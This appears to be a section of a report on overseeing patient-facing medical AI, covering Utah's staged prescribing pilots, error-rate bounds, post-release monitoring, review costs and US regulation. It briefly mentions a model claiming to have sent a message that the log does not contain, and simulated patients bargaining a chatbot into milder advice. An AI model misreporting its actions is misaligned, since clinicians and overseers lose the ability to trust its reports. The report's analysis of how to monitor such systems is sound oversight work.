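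### Staged release in Utah

Utah is running a more formal version of staged release. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

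If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with no serious error, that limit falls to 0.6%. At an error rate of 1%, the physician should find about one error among the first 100 patients and can stop it. There should be about four errors among the next 400, and those patients may use the treatment before anyone reviews the decision.

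The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for small groups of patients. Suppose that 2% of patients have a reason to avoid one of the treatments, such as pregnancy. The first 500 patients would include about ten of them, and ten correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that group. If the AI never asked about pregnancy, the physician might not be able to tell which patients these were.

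Weekly sampling reveals problems slowly. Suppose the AI treats 500 patients a week, the physician checks 20, and one prescription in 200 contains a serious error. The physician would need about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. By then, about 75 patients would have received a faulty prescription. These numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense to start with acne creams, which are less dangerous than most medicines.

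An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, uses different thresholds. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. If physicians found no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%. Because each class is reviewed separately, good results for other drugs can't mask a problem with one. Checking a percentage rather than a fixed weekly number keeps the share reviewed from shrinking as the service grows.

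### Watching after release

Clean results stop applying when the model changes. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, testers reran the same prompts on successive models and found that 21.5% of the responses that had been appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate in later versions. Those models are obsolete, and the testers had chosen the prompts to provoke errors. But a service that replaces its model still can't rely on the old model's 3,000 clean conversations, and at 20 a day, Hartford's clinicians would need 150 days to read another 3,000.

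Careful testing between versions can still remove many faults. Mukherjee and colleagues report that advice risking severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00% over successive versions of Hippocratic AI's phone system, before patients used it. They call this complete elimination, but the margin of error they give for the first figure implies a test of roughly 14,000 interactions. A test of that size with no failures could not rule out a rate of about one in 4,700.

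Supervised pilots may also make a system look better than it is. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the patients in their trial knew a physician was watching, which may have improved the results. In ordinary use, nobody is watching, and patients may write less carefully.

There is little evidence from that stage. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* searched the literature up to August 2026 and found that systematic reviews consistently identify the lack of assessment after release as a critical gap. Laurah Turner, a medical educator at the University of Cincinnati, asked Palmer how Hartford would find out if a patient was under-triaged and no review agent flagged the case.

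A health system could use its own records to find some of an assistant's serious errors. It could list the patients who came to its emergency department within three days of the assistant advising them to wait, and have clinicians read those conversations first. Clinicians would find more serious errors per hour this way than by reading a random sample. The list would miss people who went to another hospital or died at home, so the health system would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate.

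### What the checks cost

Automated checks add little delay. In Wind and colleagues' study, filling the models' input with retrieved text raised the average response time from 18 seconds to 27, which most patients would tolerate. Waiting for a clinician can take much longer. If the assistant holds back its answer about apixaban until someone approves it on Monday, the woman will have to decide about four more tablets before she sees it.

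Needless referrals cost patients money, waste their time, and take appointments from others. A model can make these mistakes and still miss emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test. More caution in every case would have led to even more needless referrals, so the better remedy is a question that distinguishes emergencies from cases that don't need a referral.

False alarms from automatic graders use up reviewers' time and attention. A service can reduce this load by sending reviewers only the cases that need judgement. Software can block a model's claim to have sent a message when the log contains no such message, and the model can ask the patient for missing facts.

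Strict rules also have drawbacks. Once PatientGPT advises urgent or emergency care, it stops answering questions. This prevents a frightened patient from getting milder advice by bargaining, as the simulated patients did in *SIM-UT*. But a patient without a car can't then ask how to get to the hospital or clinic, so the final message has to include a way she can use.

### What regulators require

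No general rule in the United States requires patient-facing chatbots to pass the checks described above. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from medical device regulation, but the exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends largely on its intended use. That is probably one reason Hartford states that PatientGPT does not diagnose or prescribe, and why OpenAI's terms contain a similar statement.

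California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, comes closest to regulating unsupervised use. Health facilities and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must disclose this and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed are exempt. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether the advice is right, and the effect of general notices like this disclosure on patients is uncertain. The instructions for reaching a person are more useful, provided that someone answers outside office hours.

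Utah sets conditions for one product at a time, so Nolla's review stages don't bind other chatbots. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant licensing agency can agree to relax existing rules for a limited, supervised period. Nolla's permission lasts 12 months, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the permission is not an endorsement. Laws that the agreement doesn't waive still apply, and patients who suffer physical harm can still use them to seek remedies from the company.

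In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, and the state replied the next day in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). By October, Utah had added three more pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).
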